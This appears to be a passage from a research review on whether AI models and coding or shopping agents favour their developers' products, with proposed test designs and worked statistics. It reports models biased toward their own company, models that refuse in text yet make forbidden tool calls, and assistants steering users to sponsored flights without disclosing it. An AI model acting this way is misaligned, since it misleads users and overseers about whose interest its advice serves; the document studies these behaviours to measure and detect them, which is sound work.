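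The researchers then added one line to the system prompt telling the model which model it was. GPT-4o again favoured the name GPT more than 90 per cent of the time when the line gave its true identity, but less than 1 per cent of the time when the line identified it as the rival. Gemini's preference for its own name over Claude's fell from 90 per cent with the true identity to 12 per cent with the false one.

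The effect extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 per cent of answers when given its true identity and in 10 per cent when given the rival's. The researchers also told models that they were Kingo, an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI. The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI, which they could not have known from their training data. This experiment resembles the Norvane test proposed earlier, but it uses word associations instead of purchases.

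In the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, merely mentioning a name didn't seem to produce the preference, because the line "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's preference unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly. The researchers take this as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role. That inference is less secure than the one about names, since a model could play the role of ChatGPT and still fail to correct for the bias that comes with it.

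Identity also affected ratings of software. In one scenario, the researchers posed as an executive considering a security product that ran on either GPT or Gemini. When GPT-4o had its true identity, it rated the GPT version 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini version 5.62. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Changing the identity shifted the gap between the two ratings by about 0.4 points. Across similar tests with job candidates, security products and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

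Those comparisons cover only three scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to other products. The models are also old, and they only rated the options. A difference of 0.4 points might change a close decision but not one where a rival is clearly better.

Knowing its own identity doesn't always bias a model. Claude Code and Codex both run with wrappers that could make their identities clear, yet they graded code without a meaningful home bias, perhaps partly because code contains a lot of evidence about its quality. An executive's short description of a security product gives the model little to assess apart from the brand. The difference between judging and acting, which the next section examines, might also explain the contrast.

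### When the companies own the tools

Codex and Claude Code also differ in how often they recommend tools their companies have bought. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave them identical requests in five software projects without naming any tools. Two of the 12 categories included a product that one of the companies had bought. OpenAI owns Statsig, which lets programmers switch features on for selected users, and Anthropic owns Bun, which runs JavaScript programs.

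| Tool (owner) | Codex recommended it | Claude Code recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Statsig (OpenAI) | 20 of 75 responses (27%) | 0 of 75 (0%) |
| Bun (Anthropic) | 4 of 30 responses (13%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Lack of awareness doesn't explain these gaps. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 per cent of its responses on the subject without making it the main recommendation, and Codex mentioned Bun in 73 per cent.

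But the two products also disagreed about tools that neither company owns. Claude Code recommended Twilio for text messages and notifications 59 per cent of the time and Codex 25 per cent, a gap of 34 points. For running code close to users, Codex recommended Cloudflare Workers 49 per cent of the time and Claude Code 9 per cent, a gap of 40 points. The 27-point gap for Statsig is smaller than both. The 50-point gap for Bun is larger, but the 30 responses per agent come from only about ten distinct cases, because the researchers ran each request three times. Ong warns that documentation, training data and default instructions could each produce the same pattern.

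Ong ran each model only in its own company's wrapper, so these results can't separate the model's effect from the wrapper's either. Ownership could influence the choice only if the model had information about the acquisition or someone had built a preference into the training or the wrapper. A tester could begin by asking each model who owns Statsig and Bun, first with the wrapper and then without.

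### A default built into the product

A product sometimes favours its own company only because of what the company has connected to it, even though the model has no preference. OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are an example. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* describes them as agents that run on their own cloud computers, use GPT-6 Astra and keep working towards a user's goals with little supervision.

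A benchmark by the research company Amplifying found that, by default, Dots built apps on OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare's technology, instead of separate services from other companies. In a comparison published on 6 October 2026, Amplifying gave Dots and Meta's agent, Muse, the same request for an app. Dots published the app through ChatGPT Sites, while Muse built apps on a local server and tried to make them publicly accessible but did not finish.

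OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes a service for creating, publishing and sharing websites and small apps in ChatGPT. If Dots can publish there directly but would need a new account and access keys to use another host, almost any model would choose ChatGPT Sites. That choice also benefits the user, since a published app is more useful than an unfinished one. A fair test would connect Dots to an equally easy-to-use rival host and count how often it still chose OpenAI's.

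Amplifying, which also published Ong's comparison, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells developer-tool companies data on how often coding agents choose their products, along with advice on improving the results. Those companies have more reason to buy if they believe that agents' defaults decide which products succeed. This is a reason to want independent replications, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

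### Why the two are hard to separate

In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to test when Claude Code and Codex use an existing library and when they write the code themselves. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and have not yet reported results. They point out that neither product, in its default setup, lets a tester vary the model and the surrounding tool independently, so any difference between the products will be a combined effect of the model and the tool. To separate the two, they suggest using Aider or Cline, open-source coding agents that can work with models from different companies.

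The plan varies parts of the setup one at a time, though it doesn't compare first-party products with rivals. For example, the researchers will put the same instruction in a project file, which the agent always reads, and in a skill, which the agent has to decide to open. They will record whether the agent opens the skill, because otherwise they might mistake an unopened skill for an ineffective one. A self-preferencing test also needs to separate the effect of the skill's one-line description from the effect of the rest of the skill. If the theory about claude-api is right, the description can affect the choice even when the agent never opens the rest.

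Lulla and colleagues also cite evidence that the model matters. An earlier survey of Claude Code found that the libraries it recommended changed when a release introduced a new model, but not when a release changed only the surrounding tool. This is compatible with Free Systems' results, because a wrapper that includes instructions about Anthropic's SDK could determine that choice, while the model's training determines choices the wrapper's instructions don't cover.

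### An experiment that could settle it

A tester could separate the model's effect from the product's by running three models in each of three wrappers. The models would be Claude, GPT and a control whose developer sells neither SDK, and the wrappers would be Claude Code's, Codex's and a neutral one. Because the commercial products are built around their own companies' models, the tester might have to copy their instructions and tools into an open-source runtime. The tester should first check that Claude makes the same choices in the copy of Claude Code as in the original, since a difference would mean the copy is missing something important.

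Let p(m, w) be how often model m chooses Anthropic's SDK in wrapper w. For Claude and Claude Code, three differences matter:

- model effect = p(Claude, neutral) − p(control, neutral),
- wrapper effect = p(control, Claude Code) − p(control, neutral),
- interaction = [p(Claude, Claude Code) − p(Claude, neutral)] − [p(control, Claude Code) − p(control, neutral)].

The interaction measures how much more strongly Claude responds to Anthropic's wrapper than the control does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control chooses Anthropic's SDK 20 per cent of the time in the neutral wrapper and 70 per cent in Claude Code. Claude chooses it 25 per cent of the time in the neutral wrapper and 88 per cent in Claude Code. The model effect is 5 points (25 minus 20), the wrapper effect is 50 (70 minus 20), and the interaction is the remaining 13 points of the 68-point difference between 20 and 88 per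 cent. In this example, most of the tilt would come from wrapper instructions that affect any model.

A large interaction could mean that Claude responds to cues about its identity, but it could also reflect training with Claude Code's tools. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026) reports programmer Armin Ronacher's claim that this training makes newer Claude models worse at using other coding agents' tools. A model that struggles with an unfamiliar wrapper might choose whichever SDK it knows best. The tester should record whether each program works and check whether the pattern holds among the successful runs. Every run should also start from the same code, since Zhu and colleagues found that agents readily copy the examples around them.

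To find out which part of the wrapper matters, the tester could next remove the identity line, the company's skills and the other defaults, such as sample code that uses Anthropic's models. But removing them one at a time from the full wrapper can be misleading when two parts have overlapping effects. The table shows an example for the identity line and the skill. The first and last rates match Free Systems' results with the rival described as better, and the other two are invented.

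| Identity line | Company's skill | Chooses Anthropic's SDK |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 88% |

Adding the identity line to the bare model raises the rate by 44 points, but removing it from the full wrapper lowers the rate by only 8, from 88 to 80 per cent. The line has less effect in the full wrapper because the rate is already 80 per cent with the skill alone. Averaging the two effects attributes 26 points to the identity line. The same calculation attributes 46 points to the skill, and together they account for the full 72-point gap between the bare model and the full wrapper.

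Testing three parts gives eight combinations. Running each combination five times per task, on 25 tasks with three models, would take 3,000 runs, fewer than the roughly 3,600 decisions Free Systems collected.

The tester should also replace parts of the wrapper instead of only deleting them, because a deletion shortens the prompt as well as changes its content. A skill for OpenAI's SDK with the same length and wording would replace claude-api, and a line naming OpenAI's model would replace the identity line. If the choice follows the skill regardless of the model's stated identity, the deployer can fix the tilt by listing both companies' skills or neither. If it follows the identity line, rewriting the skills won't be enough. If Claude still chooses Anthropic's SDK more often than the control does after all such cues are removed, the remaining preference must come from the model itself.

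## Whether acting tilts more than recommending

An agent could give balanced advice about hotels and still book its own company's room most of the time. Detecting this requires measuring the stated tilt as well as the action-level tilt. The stated tilt is how much more often a model favours the first-party option than a suitable baseline when it only recommends, ranks or praises. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in general terms with its decisions in specific scenarios.

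Asking a model for a recommendation takes much less work than building a mock shop, but it will miss part of the problem if models tilt more when they act. No published experiment seems to have measured the tilt in both recommending and acting for one model, with the same wrapper and the same options, including a first-party product. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the comparison.

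### One pick instead of a list

An agent that books a Lisbon room for a traveller must pick one of the two, whereas it could describe both if the traveller had only asked for advice. A faint preference that would only have changed which room it listed first can therefore decide the booking.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that three commercial models recommended well-known brands 100 per cent of the time when skincare products had identical specifications. The preference was weak, since a competitor needed a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars to end this dominance. These were recommendations, not purchases, so a tilt in recommendations can also be very large when nothing else separates the options.

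The format of an answer also matters. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the sponsored-flight experiment with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. An agent that goes straight to booking skips this step. But the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, so the table may have worked by drawing attention to the price. It might have much less effect when the options are matched.

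Stated tests can also force a single choice. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes one prompt that asks for a balanced assessment of several language models and another that asks which one is the most advanced. Comparing the first prompt with a purchase would change both whether the model acts and whether it has to choose just one option.

### Tools and defaults

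What an agent can easily do depends on what the deployer has connected. If only one of two hotels has a working booking tool, the agent may recommend either but can easily book only one. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* includes environmental constraints and vendor influence among the forces behind a coding agent's choices.

The best evidence that agents favour their own company's products more when acting than when recommending is indirect. Free Systems found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's SDK far more often inside Claude Code than through the bare API. The model wrote code in both settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude Code would have changed its advice by less. Much of what a wrapper like Claude Code adds, including the system prompt and the list of skills, is also present when the agent only answers a question.

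### Training that may not reach tool calls

A developer could train a model to write balanced answers about the developer's products. It is unknown whether that training would also affect what the model buys, but researchers have studied a similar problem with safety refusals. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refused a harmful request in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79.3 per cent) of the 266 interactions where it refused in writing.

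*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap using 2,304 prompts. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal can't fully explain the gap.

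Training on text does sometimes carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, this reduced harmful tool calls without reducing harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of calling tools for harmless requests fell to 80.7 per cent, and two other models stopped calling tools for harmless requests altogether. The experiment used a single random seed, and the paper describes it as a pilot.

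These studies show that a model's words and tool calls can differ widely, but they don't involve products. They also give reason to expect a similar gap with products only if the developer has trained the model's written answers to be balanced. Without that training, a model could favour its developer equally in its written answers and its tool calls.

### Many small choices

A request for advice usually produces one answer, whereas an agent that builds an application chooses a supplier many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent picks its company's service for each of five independent jobs 30 per cent of the time, and a control does so 20 per cent of the time. The tilt is 10 points per choice. The probability that the finished application uses at least one of the company's services is

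1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent for the agent and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent for the control,

a gap of 16 points. One service is enough to require an account with the company, so repetition increases the commercial effect even though the tilt per choice remains 10 points.

The tilt itself would grow only if early choices pushed later ones towards the company. One possible contributor is the tendency *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes, where research agents persist with their own earlier search or plan after new results show they should change it. The researchers measure this by holding the task and search results fixed and varying only whether the model treats the earlier search as its own. Like copying, though, persistence would favour whichever supplier the agent chose first, and VIBench's tilt was already present in the first file.

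### How much models favour their developers in words

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend AI models for uses such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with performance benchmarks. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the benchmarks would justify. The bias appeared in all three companies' models and was strongest in OpenAI's.

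A shift of 0.2 places is equivalent to moving a product up one place in one list out of five. How much this matters depends on where in the list it happens. A move from second place to first could change what a user buys, but a move from fifth to fourth probably wouldn't. The figure therefore can't be converted into percentage points and compared with a tilt in what agents do. The figure also depends on the benchmarks being a good measure of merit. Comparing it with how the other two companies' models rank the same products would be a useful check, although those companies have a stake in the result.

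In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in answers that aren't about products. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. The researchers changed only the company's name, which doesn't affect the correct probability. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI.

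In another test, the user shows the model a post that criticises language models and tags an AI company. The user then asks how likely any company is to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) using language models. Claude models favoured Anthropic in both tests, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. A third test, about a job offer, gave similar results.

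The GPT models showed no bias, so Claude's lean is unlikely to reflect a view of Anthropic that all models share. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found are small. They also warn against using the results to rank companies. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others. When answering the bubble question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased.

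The researchers also had coding agents grade written answers. One language model had produced all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse in one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Free Systems found no meaningful bias towards their own companies when Claude Code and Codex graded code, so even the bias in agents' stated judgments seems to depend on what they are judging.

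### "What should I use?"

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from questions an agent can answer by giving advice or by writing code. Amplifying sent Claude Code 2,430 prompts of the form "what should I use?" and introduced the results by saying that "the tool it picks is the tool that ships". Elsewhere, Ong describes what appear to be the same 2,430 cases as "app-building runs". A programmer can reject a recommendation, so a tool that an agent names may not end up in the application.

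Ong's comparison of Codex and Claude Code has the same ambiguity. Both agents only gave advice when asked for the best search service, though Claude Code offered to set it up. When asked to add access controls to an application, both wrote the code. The researchers recorded the choice as custom-built whenever a response contained working code, whatever tools the text mentioned. Codex's 27 per cent figure for Statsig therefore seems to measure mostly what Codex recommends.

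The same data show how much a stated tilt depends on what the tester counts:

| Tool (owner) | Agent | Responses that mention it | Responses that recommend it first | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Codex | 31 of 75 | 20 | 65% |
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Claude Code | 21 of 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 29 of 30 | 19 | 66% |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Codex | 22 of 30 | 4 | 18% |

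The gap between the agents roughly doubles from mentions to main recommendations, from 13 to 27 points for Statsig and from 23 to 50 for Bun. If naming a single winner can double a gap within written answers, a tester could easily mistake that effect for a difference between recommending and acting. The Bun figures need checking, because a later Amplifying report gives Codex's share as 2 per cent instead of 13.

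In that later report, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave three coding agents the same 60 questions in English and Chinese, running each agent in its own company's software. One category of questions asked which language-model API to build on. The table shows how often each agent recommended its own developer.

| Agent (developer) | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
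| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 0% | 48% |

It is hard to infer from the Chinese results how a model would act, because the answers often listed several options. Across all categories, answers in Chinese recommended 2.1 tools on average, often one for users in China and another for users abroad, while answers in English recommended 1.5. Of the Chinese answers with a single recommendation, 7 per cent named a supplier from mainland China, compared with 78 per cent of those with four or more. On the API question, Kimi recommended DeepSeek in 80 per cent of its Chinese answers and GLM in 72 per cent, more often than either recommended its own developer. If Kimi had to write code for one API, it might choose Moonshot's much less than 57 per cent of the time.

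Kimi's reasoning also included the practical justification that developers in China can access and pay for DeepSeek and Moonshot more easily than foreign services. Easier access and payment are merits of the product, so the change between languages isn't good evidence of self-preferencing.

Claude Code's result is the best evidence against the idea that agents' recommendations are generally more balanced than their actions. Claude Code recommended Anthropic every time. In English, Kimi did so 57 per cent of the time and GLM 19 per cent. Claude Code's tilt in recommendations is therefore 43 points with Kimi as the control and 81 with GLM, and both figures are larger than any tilt in actions in VIBench. Kimi and GLM are imperfect controls because their developers compete with Anthropic and they ran in different wrappers, though neither promoted its own developer in English. On this question,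 Claude Code's actions could not favour Anthropic more often than its recommendations already do.

### From advice to purchase

Even if a model tilts equally when it recommends and when it acts, the effect on what people buy can differ, because a user has to accept a recommendation before it leads to a purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how often people do this by having 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so a reader who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

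| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

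A reader's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

Persuasion had a large effect on which book readers chose, while position alone had little. The labels and the warning reduced the effect of persuasion by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Almost 39 per cent of readers in the basic persuasion condition still chose a book that the chatbot wasn't promoting. As a rough estimate, if a fraction r of readers followed the promotion and the rest chose at random, then 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.612, so just over half followed it.

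The same reasoning connects a stated tilt to purchases. Suppose that a model recommends the first-party room with probability s, a control recommends it with probability c, and users follow either recommendation with probability r. If the remaining users choose in the same way whichever model they asked, then

tilt in purchases = r × (s − c).

If an agent's recommendations tilt 10 points toward its own company's products and half of that tilt carries through to purchases (r = 0.5), purchases shift by 5 points. When the agent buys without asking, r is effectively 1, so purchases shift by the full 10 points.

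Needing the user's consent therefore limits the effect of a biased recommendation, but it is not a strong safeguard. Most readers did not notice the persuasion, and when the researchers revealed it, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. The models in the experiment were explicitly told to promote sponsored books, so a model that leaned slightly towards its own company without instructions would probably persuade fewer people.

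Many users still want to approve purchases themselves. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 per cent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

### Existing comparisons of saying and doing

VIBench found a larger tilt in agentic runs, where models wrote code over many steps, than when they wrote code in a single response. The models committed to a supplier in code in both settings, and nobody asked them which supplier they would recommend. The result therefore doesn't show whether acting makes favouritism worse than recommending does.

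Free Systems' results suggest a similar contrast, in which agents grade code even-handedly but strongly prefer their own company's SDK. However, grading finished code is a different task from choosing a service. An agent could grade code fairly and still both recommend and use its own company's SDK every time, with no gap between what it recommends and what it does.

Shimizu and colleagues come closest to comparing advising with acting in shopping. They gave 16 models a product and recorded how far each model went, from recommending it to completing the purchase. When the prompt asked only for a suggestion, the models stopped at recommending, which hid any tendency to go too far. The researchers therefore delegated the purchase in the prompt and told the models that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. Models then bought products even when they had reported that important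 information was missing. An advice test can thus miss behaviour that appears only when the agent has authority to act, but the experiment did not vary who owned the product.

Betley and colleagues also didn't vary ownership, but they compared preferences with choices in the same models. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly, even when they had a clock they could use to choose randomly. The same preferences therefore seem to influence both statements and choices, though a correlation can't show which they influence more.

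### A paired test

To measure the gap directly, a tester would give an affiliated model and a non-affiliated control the same requests under two conditions. In one, the model names the single room it would recommend. In the other, it books a room. The model version, system prompt, tool list, skills and listings stay the same. The tester balances the order of the rooms and the ownership labels as in any other sandbox test. The gap is then

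gap = [a(m) − a(c)] − [s(m) − s(c)],

where a is the rate of booking the first-party room, s is the rate of recommending it, m is the affiliated model and c is the control.

The recommendation and the booking have to take place in separate sessions. If the agent had just recommended a room, it would probably book the same one for consistency, and the test would show no gap between recommending and booking. The agent should also have the same tools listed in both conditions, with an instruction not to use them when the user wants only advice. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing the tool list.

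Two more conditions would help explain a gap between acting and recommending. Comparing an open request for suggestions with the request for a single recommendation would show how much of the tilt comes from having to name just one option. Asking for a single recommendation with no tools listed would show how much comes from the tool list.

Some agents will ask for confirmation instead of booking. The tester should count these cases separately and record which room the agent proposed. An agent might choose each room half the time, but book its own company's room at once and ask permission before booking the rival's. Its choices would show no tilt, but the user would have a chance to refuse only the rival's room.

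### A worked example of the gap

These numbers are invented, with 200 requests for each model in each condition.

| Condition | Affiliated model | Control | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the first-party room | 110 of 200 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | +5 points |
| Books the first-party room | 140 of 200 (70%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | +18 points |

The gap is 18 − 5 = 13 points. Without the control, it would look like 15 points, because the control also chose the first-party room slightly more often when booking. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the gap is

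√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 200] ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 points. A 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to +27, so the data can't yet distinguish the gap from zero.

The action-level tilt is 18 points, with an interval from about +9 to +27, which is clearly above zero. The interval for the stated tilt runs from about −5 to +15, which includes zero. To find out whether the two tilts differ, the tester has to test the gap between them. The fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that they differ, or that the model favours its company only when it acts. The gap is less certain than either tilt because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two.

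Doubling the number of requests to 400 would reduce the standard error to 4.9 points, and a 13-point gap would then be distinguishable from zero. Using the same requests in both conditions can also reduce the standard error, because much of the variation between requests cancels out if a model is more likely to book the first-party room for requests where it recommends that room. With a correlation of 0.5 for both models, the standard error would fall to about 4.9 points with the original 200 requests.

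### Four possible results

| Stated tilt | Action-level tilt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The model doesn't favour its company in this task, or the test is too small to detect it |
| None | Positive | Tools or defaults favour the company, or training for balanced answers doesn't reach tool calls |
| Positive | None | The model praises its company, but details it checks while booking decide the purchase |
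| Positive | Positive | A preference in the model, or text in the wrapper, affects both |

If a model favours its own company's products only when it acts, an audit based on questions would miss it. A tester who finds this pattern should give the rival an equally good tool and repeat the bookings. If the tilt disappears, the deployer can fix it by changing the tools. If it remains, the model's training is the more likely cause.

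A tilt that appears only in recommendations affects purchases through the people who follow them, so it would matter more in a chatbot than in an agent that buys on its own. When recommendations and actions both tilt towards the company's products, the sizes of the tilts still need comparing, since +5 and +18 would have different consequences from +18 and +18. If they are about equal, asking for a single recommendation could be a simpler substitute for a full sandbox test with that product.

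Either tilt can also be negative. A developer might train its model to be modest about the company's products, which would lower the stated tilt but perhaps leave the model's purchases unchanged. If the stated tilt were −5 points and the action-level tilt were +15, their average would be +5, which would hide the 20-point gap between them.

Showing that a model has little or no tilt takes more data than detecting a large one. With 200 requests per model, the interval around a tilt of zero runs from about −10 to +10 points, so the test could miss a bias as large as the average in VIBench's direct runs. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 770 independent requests for each model in each condition.

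## Whether tool-choice results carry over to shopping and booking

The direct evidence of favouritism comes from agents that write code and may not apply to agents that buy kettles or book rooms. Most companies that train models sell cloud services and access to those models, but few apart from Amazon sell household goods or hotel nights. In a shop, the first-party option therefore usually belongs to the deployer, and training is unlikely to have made a model bought from another company favour that deployer. Listings also show prices and ratings side by side, which gives the agent more information for comparing options than it has when asked to set up file storage.

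The deployer often controls the shop as well as the agent. It can influence the agent's choice through the order of the product list, a badge on a product or a line in the system prompt. Several experiments have measured these influences, but almost none have varied who owns the product.

### How ACES estimates what moves a choice

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES, which uses real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to buy something that would suit a typical person. The tags they added at random were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation) and a warning that only a few items were left.

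Because everything changes at once, counting purchases can't show what caused them. The researchers instead fitted a conditional logit model, which assumes that the agent gives product j in scenario i the score

Vᵢⱼ = β_pos·xᵢⱼ + β_tag·tᵢⱼ + β_price·ln(priceᵢⱼ) + β_rating·ratingᵢⱼ + β_rev·ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + θⱼ,

where x records the product's position and t its tags. The probability of buying it is exp(Vᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(Vᵢₖ) over all eight products. The term θⱼ absorbs whatever stays the same about a product, such as its brand and picture, so β_tag reflects how the same product fares with and without a tag.

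The table shows how each change affects a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10 per cent of the time. The tag and rating figures are the researchers' own conversions, from the October 2025 version of the paper. The figures in the other two rows come from applying the same formula to the researchers' published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
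|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Price cut by 10 per cent | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

A seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could raise its price by 65 to 138 per cent, depending on the model, without losing sales. The "Sponsored" tag reduces sales about as much as a price rise of 9 to 17 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made the badge matter less, but some of the position effect remained.

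These sizes apply to models from 2025. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports that tags, prices and ratings had effects in the same directions, but it doesn't give their sizes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes another mock web shop, ABxLab, where prices, ratings and psychological nudges also shifted agents' choices substantially.

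### A label can repel or attract

Agents are less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one labelled "Overall Pick", even though the shop adds both labels. A label such as "Our own brand" could have either effect, because an agent might read it as advertising or as a sign that the shop vouches for the product.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two kettles that are identical except that one has a label. By the ACES estimates, a label that worked like "Sponsored" would reduce the labelled kettle's share of choices from 50 per cent to between 43 and 47 per cent, and one that worked like "Overall Pick" would raise it to between 69 and 87 per cent. Neither result would show that the three models favour the shop's owner, since they have no tie to the shop. A tester who adds the owner's name to a listing therefore measures the agent's reaction to the label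 and any effect of affiliation together.

A label could have an even larger effect on matched options. In a separate ACES test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 bought that one about 91 per cent of the time. The logit model would predict only about 15 per cent, even for a 10 per cent discount, because the researchers fitted it to products that differed in many ways. A tester therefore can't apply an effect measured on varied products to matched ones.

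Badges also give a shop a way to favour its own brand without changing the agent. If the shop awards "Overall Pick" to its own kettle, any company's agent will tend to buy it. Comparing the shop's own agent with a non-affiliated control would then show no bias, even though the shop had favoured its own product.

### Amazon's Buy Box and an outside agent

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, an algorithm called the Buy Box chooses the default seller. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave language models the offers for real Amazon products, asked them to choose a seller, and compared the models' choices with the Buy Box's.

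The models gave more weight to sellers' ratings and prices than the Buy Box did, while the Buy Box heavily favoured goods that Amazon sold or shipped, so the two often disagreed. An earlier study of the same data had found a similar difference between the Buy Box and human shoppers. Among the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, and Mistral-Nemo gave more to ratings and feedback.

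Users could change these priorities with a simple instruction. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when asked to focus on price. When asked for fast delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3 per cent of the time, up from 53.9 per cent.

An independent agent could therefore counteract a platform's preference for itself, as long as the agent sees all the offers. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the Buy Box's preference is unjustified, because real offers aren't matched. Amazon may deliver more reliably or handle returns better in ways that the listed features don't capture. The comparison also doesn't show what an agent run by Amazon would choose, because the models are mostly small and none comes from Amazon.

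### When the deployer asks for sponsored flights

Deployers can also ask the agent to favour certain sellers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt encouraged it to prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. They worded this as a suggestion, so a model could decline without disobeying. They chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, which kept any preference for particular airlines from affecting the result.

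In the recommendation experiment, the assistant had to suggest one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Models recommended it more often when the message suggested that the user was well-off (64.1 per cent on average) than when it suggested that the user was poorer (48.6 per cent).

Changing the prompt didn't always reduce recommendations of the sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 per cent of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became less likely to recommend it whether the prompt put the customer or the company first.

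In the purchase experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked the assistant to book a flight with it. The researchers checked whether the assistant brought up the sponsored alternative instead of just booking the flight. The table averages the published rates over types of user and levels of reasoning. The last column covers only replies that mentioned the alternative.

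| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Interrupted a specified booking | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
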